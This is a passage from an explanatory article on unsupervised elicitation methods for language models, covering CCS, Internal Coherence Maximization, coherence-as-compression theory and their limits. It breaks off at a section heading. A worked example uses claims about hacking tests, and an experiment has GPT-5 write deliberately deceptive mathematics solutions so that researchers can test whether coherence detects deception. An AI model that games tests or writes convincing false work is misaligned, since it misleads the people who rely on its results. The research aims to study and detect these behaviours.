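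These findings show that something correlated with truth is prominent on standard benchmarks, but they can't show that it is truth. People wrote or checked the answers, and what a well-informed person would say agrees with the truth on nearly all of them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out a hidden assumption in CCS. Normalisation removes the most salient difference within a pair, the last word, and CCS then relies on the next most salient difference being knowledge. That isn't always the case, even when the distractions are less artificial. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that CCS followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness on a set of political statements.

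Another defence is that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of many groups, and each group's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. For the same reason, they expect further consistency rules to exclude only the most trivial distracting features. This is also a challenge for later methods, such as the one in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which looks for a whole set of labels that fit together.

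Their evidence for this wider claim is weaker than their case against CCS. When they tried to recover the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought their hypothesis was probably right, but were less sure than before. Five of the researchers, when polled, put the probability that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems above 95 per cent, and the probability for consistency-based methods in general at 70 per cent.

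To support the claim that truth is the strongest feature, researchers would need a measure of strength that does not depend on what CCS finds, because otherwise the claim is circular. They would also need questions on which the truth differs from popular opinion and from the views of anyone mentioned in the prompt. A probe trained with labels could confirm that the model represents the truth about those questions. CCS would then have to find that representation across many models and datasets, with the prompt, layer and sign all chosen without labels.

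Such a test would still not distinguish what the model knows from its representation of what a well-informed person would say. Farquhar and colleagues would change their minds if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found a loss whose logic favours the model's own knowledge. They would also change their minds if there were an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered.

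## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels that predict one another

CCS cannot single out truth because almost any set of answers can be free of contradictions. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also required the labels to predict one another, so that a language model given all the labels but one can predict the missing one. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that meet both requirements, and the model then trains on them.

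Mutual predictability rules out most of the labellings that CCS would accept. Nearly all of them look random, so the other labels wouldn't help predict the last one. But some wrong labellings would still pass, such as one that depends only on whether a question begins with "Is" or "Are". A model could learn that rule from a few examples and predict all the labels. ICM therefore relies on correctness being easier for the model to recognise than rules like this one.

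### Scoring a set of labels

ICM needs a task written as claims to be labelled true or false. In Alpaca, each claim is that one response is more helpful and harmless than another. In TruthfulQA, each claim is a possible answer to a question, and in GSM8K, each is a worked solution. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the base model gives the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

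For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

To compute each term, ICM puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and takes the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this sum as a substitute for the joint probability of all the labels, which would take more compute to calculate.

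A set of identical labels is also easy to predict. After a hundred examples marked "True", a model will expect the next label to be "True" as well, almost regardless of the claim. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues count contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules forbid marking two different answers to the same question, or two opposed comparisons, as both true. The full score is

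$$U(D) = \alpha \, \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The researchers always started with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was too slow.

An appendix to the paper uses four statements about honesty and hacked tests as an example. Hacking a test means writing code that passes it without solving the problem. Here is an adaptation with invented wording and probabilities:

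1. Admitting a mistake is better than hiding it.
2. Hiding a mistake is better than admitting it.
3. Solving the problem is better than hacking the tests.
4. Hacking the tests is better than solving the problem.

Suppose that, in each labelling below, the model gives all four labels the same probability when it sees the other three.

| Labelling of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | $\alpha \mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
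|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: true, false, true, false | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Mixed: true, false, false, true | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Reversed: false, true, false, true | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The mixed labelling favours both honesty and hacking the tests. It contains no contradiction, so a consistency rule alone would allow it. It scores badly because it doesn't follow a single idea of good behaviour, which makes each label hard to predict from the others.

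However, the sensible labelling scores lower than "all true". The all-true labelling contains two contradictions, and the double sum counts each in both orders, giving a penalty of 4. This is too small to outweigh the labelling's greater predictability. With these probabilities, "all true" scores higher whenever $\alpha$ is above 18.5, including at 20, 30 and 50. A larger dataset of opposed pairs wouldn't change this, because the gain in predictability and the number of contradictions would grow at the same rate. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions in practice, so ICM also repairs them directly.

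Repairing contradictions cannot correct the reversed labelling in comparisons between two responses, because reversing every label there creates no contradictions. A model that inferred from the prompt that "True" marks the worse behaviour could predict every label. Only the model's prior expectations count against this labelling. The model was trained on a great deal of text in which people prefer honesty to deceit, so it assigns the reversed labels a lower probability. Questions with several possible answers offer some extra protection, since reversing the labels on one right answer and two different wrong ones would mark two incompatible answers as true.

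Wen and colleagues' rule only forbids two opposed claims from both being labelled true, so marking all four claims false would also satisfy it. To exclude this, the rule has to require opposite labels for opposed claims. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues enforced this stricter rule on the Alpaca comparisons in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*.

### Searching for the best labels

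Checking every labelling of 2,560 examples is impossible, so ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing. This technique accepts some changes for the worse early on, to avoid getting stuck, and fewer of them later. The search works as follows:

1. Choose eight examples, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones, such as another answer to the same question, get priority.
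3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable when it sees all the other labels.
4. Repair any contradictions that this causes.
5. Calculate the change in the score, $\Delta$. Keep the new set of labels if $\Delta$ is positive. Otherwise, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The temperature $T$ controls how willing the search is to accept a lower score. (It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature of a language model.) At step $n$, it is

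$$T = \max\left(0.01,\; \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \log n}\right).$$

With natural logarithms, $T$ falls from 10 at the first step to 3.0 at the tenth and 1.3 at the thousandth. A change that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the first step, 19 per cent at the tenth and 2 per cent at the thousandth. The minimum of 0.01 makes no practical difference, because $T$ would still be about 0.7 after a million steps.

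Even a good new label can by itself lower the score by about 5. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, it adds $50 \log 0.9 = -5.3$. The score rises overall only if the new label makes the existing ones predictable enough to outweigh this drop. With 100 labels already in place, their probabilities would have to rise by about 0.1 per cent on average. This also explains why a large $\alpha$ can slow the search. Wen and colleagues report that it usually produces better labels but can make the algorithm reject new ones too often.

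The number of starting labels is a compromise. The search often got stuck with poor labels when it started with a random label on every example or with the model's own zero-shot predictions. When it started with no labels, the model had too little context about the task and did little better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the repair step with simple sums. Suppose the set already wrongly labels "5 + 5 = 8" as true, and the model labels a new claim, "5 + 5 = 10", as true too. ICM compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims, such as accepting 8 and rejecting 10 or the reverse, and picks the highest-scoring one before deciding whether to keep the new label. Otherwise, a correct label that contradicted several earlier mistakes would appear to make the set worse, and the search might reject it.

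The published pseudocode keeps a repair only if it raises $U$, which could defeat this purpose. In the example about honesty and hacked tests, the contradictory labelling has a higher $U$ than the sensible one, so the algorithm would leave the contradictions in place. The paper's prose description of the repair does not include this condition, and neither does the version of ICM that the researchers later used for larger datasets.

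In a test with 128 examples, ICM took between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per label on average, depending on the task. But each step takes a lot of computation, because scoring the set once requires a separate prediction for every label in it. The total computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) report in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* that one search took four to six hours. All the labelled examples also have to fit in the prompt, so the method does not work with long texts.

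### Results against golden and human labels

For the main experiments, Wen and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. ICM labelled 2,560 training examples each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 2,048 for Alpaca. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on these labels and tested them on separate examples. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

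| Task | No training | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | about 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
| Alpaca | about 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

CCS did much worse, scoring 63.0 per cent on TruthfulQA and 53.0 per cent on Alpaca, even though the researchers used the better of its two possible directions. ICM also did better than training on labels from GPT-4o or prompting Llama's commercial chat models without further training.

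Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true". To make sure no labels had leaked into training, they repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran it from a file without labels. One of them also replicated the findings with a different codebase and the base model of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These checks may have missed a leak in TruthfulQA. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this dataset used the golden labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. A question with five answers therefore had only two permitted labellings instead of 32.

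One question, for example, asks for the largest European city that isn't a national capital, and its answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These four have the same golden label, so a model that knows London is a capital can correctly reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it. Deleting the labels from the file wouldn't prevent this if the file still showed which answers shared a label. ICM's 90.9 per cent is therefore not strictly label-free.

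GSM8K doesn't have this problem, because software can check whether two solutions end in different numbers. Its golden labels came partly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the intermediate steps of each solution against the reference solution. On a test of 2,971 solutions, ICM came very close to training on golden labels, which gave about 33 more correct judgements.

The Alpaca result compares ICM with ordinary crowdsourced labels. One person labelled each training example, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM's 2.5-point advantage is about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. This is good evidence that its labels were at least as useful as those of a single crowdworker, but it doesn't show that they would beat careful human judgement.

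On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. One would expect this if the method mainly elicits knowledge already in the model.

The benchmarks are public, so the models might have seen the answers in training. Wen and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, partly because the base models did little better than guessing. That is weak evidence, since a base model may know an answer and still fail to give it in an unfamiliar format. A better argument is that Wen and colleagues used Llama models, which had not shown the large gains from random rewards that Shao and colleagues found with Qwen.

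The researchers also wanted a task on which language models are much better than people. They used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. Five experienced readers were right on 60 per cent of 100 test pairs. ICM reached about 80 per cent, the same as golden labels. The researchers wanted to see how well ICM could bring out an ability that the model already had, not to get better at predicting gender.

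A sample of 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate of human accuracy, but a gap of 20 points is too large to be a sampling error. The readers did only slightly better than guessing, so the model had no strong human consensus to reproduce instead of the truth. A harder test would use questions to which most people confidently give the same wrong answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried more realistic datasets in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found that none of the techniques was reliable.

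### Do coherent labels teach better?

Language models can often learn from examples even when some of the labels are wrong, so ICM might do well simply because its labels are accurate enough. To test this, Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random. Llama models always did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with these other sets.

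The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If ICM wrongly rejects every correct solution that skips a step, for example, its labels still follow a clear rule that is close to the right one, whereas random errors would make the pattern harder to see. But if labels with systematic errors are easier to learn from, the model may also learn those errors more readily. On a task where the model's most natural rule is badly wrong, coherence could make the training worse.

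Mahbub and colleagues repeated this test on four other datasets. They used ICM to predict the views of particular groups, such as people in one country or supporters of an American political party, and showed the labels to an instruction-tuned model as examples. The golden labels were each group's most common answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, the model was 71.7 per cent accurate with ICM's labels and 71.2 per cent with golden labels. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, it scored about eight points lower, no better than with no examples.

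The difference was also about eight points on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions. It was smaller but in the same direction for predicting which style of reply a user would prefer and for writing answers to political questions. The effect therefore isn't limited to the tasks in the original paper.

ICM did not help every model or every group. With OLMo-3-7B, a smaller open model, examples labelled by ICM gave worse results than no examples on three of the four datasets. On the international survey, even the largest model showed no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and did worse for Brazil.

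Mahbub and colleagues then took the three countries with the lowest scores, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, and added four human labels for each, choosing the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the others. For Nigeria, accuracy rose by 33 points to about 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when they chose the questions at random. Accuracy improved for all three countries but coherence fell, so the labels the search had originally found were more coherent and less accurate than the corrected ones.

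### Bad starting labels and missing rules

All eight random starting labels will be wrong about once in 256 searches. Wen and colleagues deliberately started the search this way on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can return to early labels and change them. With ordinary random labels, average accuracy was about the same as with eight golden labels, though results varied slightly more. The leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule may have made recovery easier, so the same test on Alpaca would have been more informative.

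Removing the consistency rules made the results on TruthfulQA moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without them almost always ended up giving every comparison the same label, as the all-true example suggests.

Wen and colleagues nevertheless regard mutual predictability as the most important part of the method, because the best results without consistency rules were often as good as those with them, although the method collapsed more often without them. They think mutual predictability also captures subtler, probabilistic kinds of consistency that simple rules miss. But none of their ablations removed only mutual predictability, which would be the most direct test of its importance. Shrivastava and colleagues later came close to ICM's results with methods that need less compute and do not optimise mutual predictability, but they could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca and author gender.

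### A preference the model cannot guess

To show the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues designed a task on which it had to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems. Only one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun", and that poem was always the correct answer. They asked the labelling model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

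The researchers attribute this to salience. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, and the search cannot discover the person's preference because it uses none of their labels. A clearer task description would probably fix this case, since a model can easily detect whether a poem mentions the sun.

Labels can also do worse than chance. They score at chance here because the person's preference is unrelated to the model's idea of quality. If the person usually preferred the poem that the model considered worse, labels based on the model's idea would be wrong more than half the time. Those labels could still be easy to predict and free of contradictions, so $U$ could be high despite the errors. Finding them would require at least a few labels from the person.

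### Training assistants without preference labels

Companies often train chat assistants with a reward model, a separate model that learns from comparisons which of two replies people prefer. The assistant then learns by reinforcement learning to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues used ICM in place of people to label the comparisons, and trained a second reward model on human labels for reference. The two versions of their paper describe different experiments:

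| | First version, June 2025 | Revision, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Comparisons labelled with ICM | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Length of reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| Scoring model | Reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Result against human labels | Won 60 per cent of comparisons | About equal on average |

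In the first version, the labels came from an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers trained an initial reward model on the 6,000 comparisons and used it to label the rest of a production dataset of nearly 400,000. They then trained the final reward model on all the labels. It scored 75.0 per cent on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2 per cent for the reward model trained on human labels.

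Both assistants were far weaker than the publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data. Haiku won 92 per cent of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

For the revision, Wen and colleagues needed a version of ICM that could handle long conversations. They replaced the long prompt with fine-tuning, in five steps:

1. The base model labels all the comparisons, and the software removes contradictions.
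2. The software divides the comparisons into groups called folds, and keeps opposed claims in the same fold.
3. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other folds and uses this copy to relabel the fold.
4. Wherever labels contradict each other, it keeps the most confident one and changes the others to agree with it.
5. It trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process from step 2 with new folds.

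Opposed claims stay together, so a model that relabels "A is better than B" has not trained on the label for "B is better than A". It has to label the claim using other comparisons because it cannot just reverse the opposed claim's label.

This procedure has no score $U$ and no cooling schedule, and it starts from the model's own predictions on every example, a starting point that often trapped the original search. The results with Claude 4 Sonnet are therefore evidence for the general idea of making labels predict one another, but they provide little evidence about the original search algorithm.

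In the revised paper, the assistant trained with ICM labels learned faster during reinforcement learning and ended with about the same average score as the one trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The first version of the paper had claimed that ICM beat human supervision.

The reward models followed a similar pattern on RewardBench. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM averaged 69 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was slightly better than human labels for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the reward models did little better than guessing, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent. It apparently learned something from those labels that ICM could not elicit.

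ICM did better relative to human supervision with Haiku than with Sonnet, the opposite of what its motivation might suggest. If human supervision were already holding back stronger models, ICM should have had a larger advantage with Sonnet. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are far better than people at a wide range of tasks. For now, its clearest advantage is where human labels are scarce, since ICM with 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat training on 512 human labels with both models.

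Anthropic's reward models, rather than people, scored the assistants. A Claude model that scores replies may share some of the biases and errors of the Claude model that labelled the training data, which could favour the assistant trained with ICM. Blind ratings by people would show whether this happened.

People also still decided what the assistant should learn, since the researchers wrote the claim that the model had to judge: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model and still requires a human-written description of the task.

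"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" suggests that developers could combine ICM with constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which people write principles for a model to follow. ICM would label which of two replies follows a principle more closely, and a reward model would learn from those labels. People would still have to check that the model interprets each principle as they intended.

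## Why coherent labels might be true: the compression argument

ICM's score doesn't measure whether labels are true, so its success needs an explanation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that self-improvement can't create information the model lacks.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision comes from pre-training. A model trained on a great deal of factual text should predict a set of true answers more easily than a set of false ones, so choosing the most predictable set would recover what the model has already learned. They prove part of this argument for learning with some labels, but the case without labels rests on a conjecture.

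### One answer for every question

A deterministic policy, in this theory, is a complete set of answers, one for each question. If $\pi(s_n)$ is the answer that the set $\pi$ gives to question $s_n$, its coherence is

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big).$$

The first term uses the probability of the first answer on its own, the second uses the probability of the second answer given the first, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability of the whole set, so coherence is the logarithm of that joint probability. (Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use the word differently, for outputs that stay consistent when the input changes in ways that don't affect the task.)

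In an example from Qiu and colleagues, people answer two questions, about which sauce they use on burgers and which they use on fries. Anyone who chooses mayonnaise for one also chooses it for the other.

| Burgers, fries | First answer | Second answer, given the first | Joint probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 1.74 |
| Mustard, ketchup | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 2.51 |

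Mustard is the more probable burger sauce on its own, but the pair of answers that includes mayonnaise has the higher joint probability because its first answer determines the second.

The last column is the coherence with its sign reversed, which is also the length of the pair's description in an ideal code. An ideal code uses shorter codewords for more probable messages, so a message with probability 1/4 takes two bits and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Mayonnaise for both has a short description because the first answer leaves nothing more to specify. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the most compressible, but only in a code based on the model's own probabilities. In that code, a complicated story that appears often in the training text can take fewer bits than a simple one that never appears.

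The definition also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. With a real language model it does, and nobody has a formal bound on the resulting error.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that some of the questions have labels. Many sets of answers match all the labels but disagree about the remaining questions. Description-length regularisation chooses between them by penalising long descriptions. With $N$ labels, it picks the set that maximises

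$$\alpha_{\text{train}}(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{-2 \log_2 \mathcal{P}(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ is the share of labels that the set matches, $\mathcal{P}$ is a prior probability distribution over sets of answers, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.10 for a set that takes 100 bits and 0.20 for one that takes 400. The longer set scores higher only if it matches about 10 percentage points more of the labels.

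Theorem 5.5 in the paper concerns the choice of prior. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the data-generating distribution, from which the correct answers come, and let $L$ be the average number of bits that the prior needs to describe a set drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than $L$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy of the chosen set is at least about

$$E_{\pi \sim \mathcal{D}}[\alpha(\pi)] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}} - L\sqrt{\frac{2}{N \log_2(1/\delta)}},$$

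where $\alpha(\pi)$ is a set's accuracy over all the questions. (The paper splits $L$ into two parts and prints one with the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the choice of prior.)

Only $L$ depends on the prior. $L$ equals the entropy of $\mathcal{D}$ plus the KL divergence between $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{P}$, so the bound is highest for the prior that best approximates $\mathcal{D}$. Qiu and colleagues argue that the best approximation available in practice is a pretrained language model. Using its joint probabilities as the prior turns the penalty for a long description into a penalty for low coherence.

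The condition on $\delta$ is demanding. Suppose that $L$ is 100 bits and $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is 1,000. With 10,000 labels, the best accuracy the theorem can guarantee is 51 per cent. A worse prior that raised $L$ to 200 bits would reduce this to 46 per cent. It takes about 2,400 labels to raise the guarantee above zero.

The researchers acknowledge that the method with the best lower bound isn't necessarily the best method. The bound may be loose, and a method with a good worst-case guarantee can still perform worse than others on typical problems. The researchers have not compared coherence with other regularisers.

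The theorem defines "accuracy" as agreement with answers drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ describes what people write, an answer counts as accurate when people would write it, whether or not it is true.

### Learning with no labels at all

A method such as ICM uses no labels, so $N$ is zero and the regularised objective is undefined. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data can take the place of the labels. Let $A$ be the answers to the unlabelled questions and $B$ the pre-training data. By the rules of probability,

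$$\log P(A \mid B) + \log P(B) = \log P(A) + \log P(B \mid A).$$

The most coherent answers for the pretrained model are those that maximise $P(A \mid B)$. Since $B$ is fixed, they also maximise the right-hand side. Its first term favours answers with a short description, and its second favours answers that would help a model predict the pre-training data. This resembles the regularised objective, with the fit to the pre-training data replacing the fit to the labels.

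The two objectives still differ, because only one has a square root and because predicting the data well isn't quite the same as being accurate on it. The researchers conjecture that the objectives become equivalent at the right number of unlabelled questions, which they expect to be roughly the number of pre-training examples relevant to the task. Their heuristic argument assumes, without proof, that total training loss grows in proportion to the number of errors and that per-question averages converge as the number of questions grows.

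With too many unlabelled questions, the answers' fit with one another can outweigh the evidence from pre-training. One suggestion is to find the right number by trial and error, but that requires some way to measure accuracy.

### Mutual predictability and circular support

Coherence predicts each answer from the earlier ones, whereas ICM's mutual predictability predicts each label from all the others. The difference matters when answers support only each other. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to the answers to two questions both being "yes" and 0.01 to both being "no". The coherence is −0.01 for the "yes" pair and −6.64 for the "no" pair. Mutual predictability gives both pairs the maximum score of zero, because in each pair one answer makes the other certain.

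A similar problem arises in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method, proposed by John Rawls, in which people start from considered judgements about cases, look for principles that accommodate them, and revise both until they fit together. Some philosophers worry that the justification is circular if judgements and principles support each other.

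Mutual predictability resembles pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of each part given all the rest. Statisticians use pseudo-likelihood when a joint probability would take too much computation. For a language model, however, the joint probability takes less computation than the pseudo-likelihood, because one pass through the list of answers computes it.

Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to favour similar answers when there are many questions, because adding more answers to an already long prompt barely changes the predictions. But if a true set of answers and a false set are equally consistent internally, the main difference between them may be the probability of their first few answers, which mutual predictability largely ignores.

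### Gibbs sampling and the experiments

Checking every set of answers is impractical, so the researchers use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method:

1. Start with an answer to every question.
2. Pick a question at random and put all the other questions and their current answers in the prompt.
3. Raise the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the power $\beta$, rescale them to sum to 1, and draw a new answer.
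4. Repeat from step 2.

This procedure doesn't need to score the whole set, and it works with free-form answers. In the long run, it visits each set with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(\pi)}$, so a higher $\beta$ favours the most coherent sets more strongly. If mixed pairs in the sauce example are very unlikely rather than impossible, the procedure gives mayonnaise for both about 30 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 79 per cent with $\beta = 5$.

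The sampler can take a very long time to reach its long-run behaviour. To get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise for both, it has to pass through a mixed pair, and raising $\beta$ makes such pairs even less likely. The search can therefore get stuck in one coherent set and never reach a better one.

For their main test, Qiu and colleagues used a faster version with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 100 questions from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, they kept a random fraction $\gamma$ of the answers as examples in the prompt and redrew the rest. Some early runs collapsed, so they drew about half of the new answers using the original prompt instead. They ran the experiment twice, each time with 100 random seeds, and added 200 held-out questions the second time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the 40 rounds.

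| $\gamma$ | First experiment, same questions | Second experiment, same questions | Second experiment, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.9 → 35.6 | 23.3 → 44.9 | 30.5 → 38.1 |
| 0.85 | 24.9 → 27.7 | 23.3 → 40.4 | 30.5 → 40.0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, including on questions outside the search. The gains on the original questions were much larger the second time, although the researchers describe the setup as the same. Meta reports 44.4 per cent for this model with a different prompt, so part of the improvement may come from better prompting. A comparison with ordinary worked examples in the prompt would have tested this.

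Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and deceptive ones that it was told to make incorrect but convincing. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each one separately. The researchers then put related solutions into groups of about five and subtracted the solutions' separate log-probabilities from the group's coherence. This difference was higher for the honest solutions.

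The result suggests that honest solutions help predict one another. But the measure that worked was the difference, whereas the theory is an argument for maximising coherence itself, which also includes the separate probabilities that favoured deception. It is also unclear whether the measure would detect deception that nobody requested.

The researchers also compared base, chat and reasoning models as priors. They correlated the coherence of answers from eight other models with those models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. As the priors grew larger, the correlation improved most for base models and least for chat models. This fits the recommendation to use a pretrained prior, but eight models are a small sample, and people's preferences are an imperfect measure of truth.

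### When the popular story is false

A popular story about Columbus contains three false claims that make one another more plausible: that educated Europeans in 1492 believed the Earth was flat, that his critics feared he would sail off the edge, and that he set out to prove them wrong.

Imagine a model that attributes 60 per cent of the relevant texts to believers in this story and 40 per cent to better-informed writers. Believers accept the first two claims with probability 0.9 each and the third with probability 0.7. Better-informed writers accept each claim with probability 0.1. The three most probable sets of answers are:

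| Labels for the three claims | Number correct | Joint probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true | 0 | 0.341 | 1.55 |
| False, false, false | 3 | 0.293 | 1.77 |
| True, true, false | 1 | 0.149 | 2.74 |

If the model judges each claim separately, it accepts the first two and rejects the third, so it gets one right. The most coherent set accepts all three and gets none right. If the popular story were true, choosing the most coherent set would raise the number correct from two to three. In both cases, coherence makes the answers fit the more probable story.

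Qiu and colleagues reply that pre-training data contradicts most coherent falsehoods, so these falsehoods have long descriptions. They require the true answers to have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the model. They predict that the method may settle on a coherent falsehood if this condition fails.

The Columbus example shows that the condition isn't sufficient. Sets drawn from this model take 2.44 bits on average, so the true set, at 1.77 bits, meets the condition. But the search still selects the popular story, because it takes only 1.55 bits. For the search to find the truth, the true set must have a shorter description than every false one. Otherwise, the theory predicts that a better search will find the misconception more reliably.

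If the model learns from a label that the first claim is false, the fully correct set becomes the most probable, at 70 per cent. Similarly, Mahbub and colleagues found that four human labels greatly improved ICM's predictions for Nigeria. Qiu and colleagues argue that people usually discover that an ideology is false because it conflicts with new observations, but label-free training doesn't have this outside information.

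The search can also favour coherence that has little to do with truth. In another of the researchers' experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones. After 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, it answered the scientific questions in the emotional style, calling photosynthesis part of "biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this example as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

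The theory also requires pre-training to make truth more probable than consistent falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could produce, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only copied the frequencies in the data would score 50 per cent.

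With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 59.0 per cent. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab+c$, the share was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when the solutions had equal lengths. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also gave correct solutions no clear advantage over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, where the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 55.6 per cent.

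The frequency of the false rule had a much larger effect. The model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed that rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did.

Krestnikov had expected models to favour truth because it is easier to compress, but making the false rule more complicated didn't make them favour the correct solution more. Krestnikov therefore no longer presents compression as a measured explanation, and makes no claim about commercial models. The experiments didn't involve a coherence search, but they suggest that pre-training won't always bias such a search towards the truth, especially when a consistent falsehood is more common.

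## Testing coherence methods against simpler baselines and harder data

ICM shows the model labelled examples, uses existing labels to choose new ones, removes contradictions, and searches for labels that predict one another. Wen and colleagues consider this last part, mutual predictability, the most important. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how close they could get to ICM's results without optimising mutual predictability, using the same four datasets and the same Llama base models.

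### Three cheap ways to get labels

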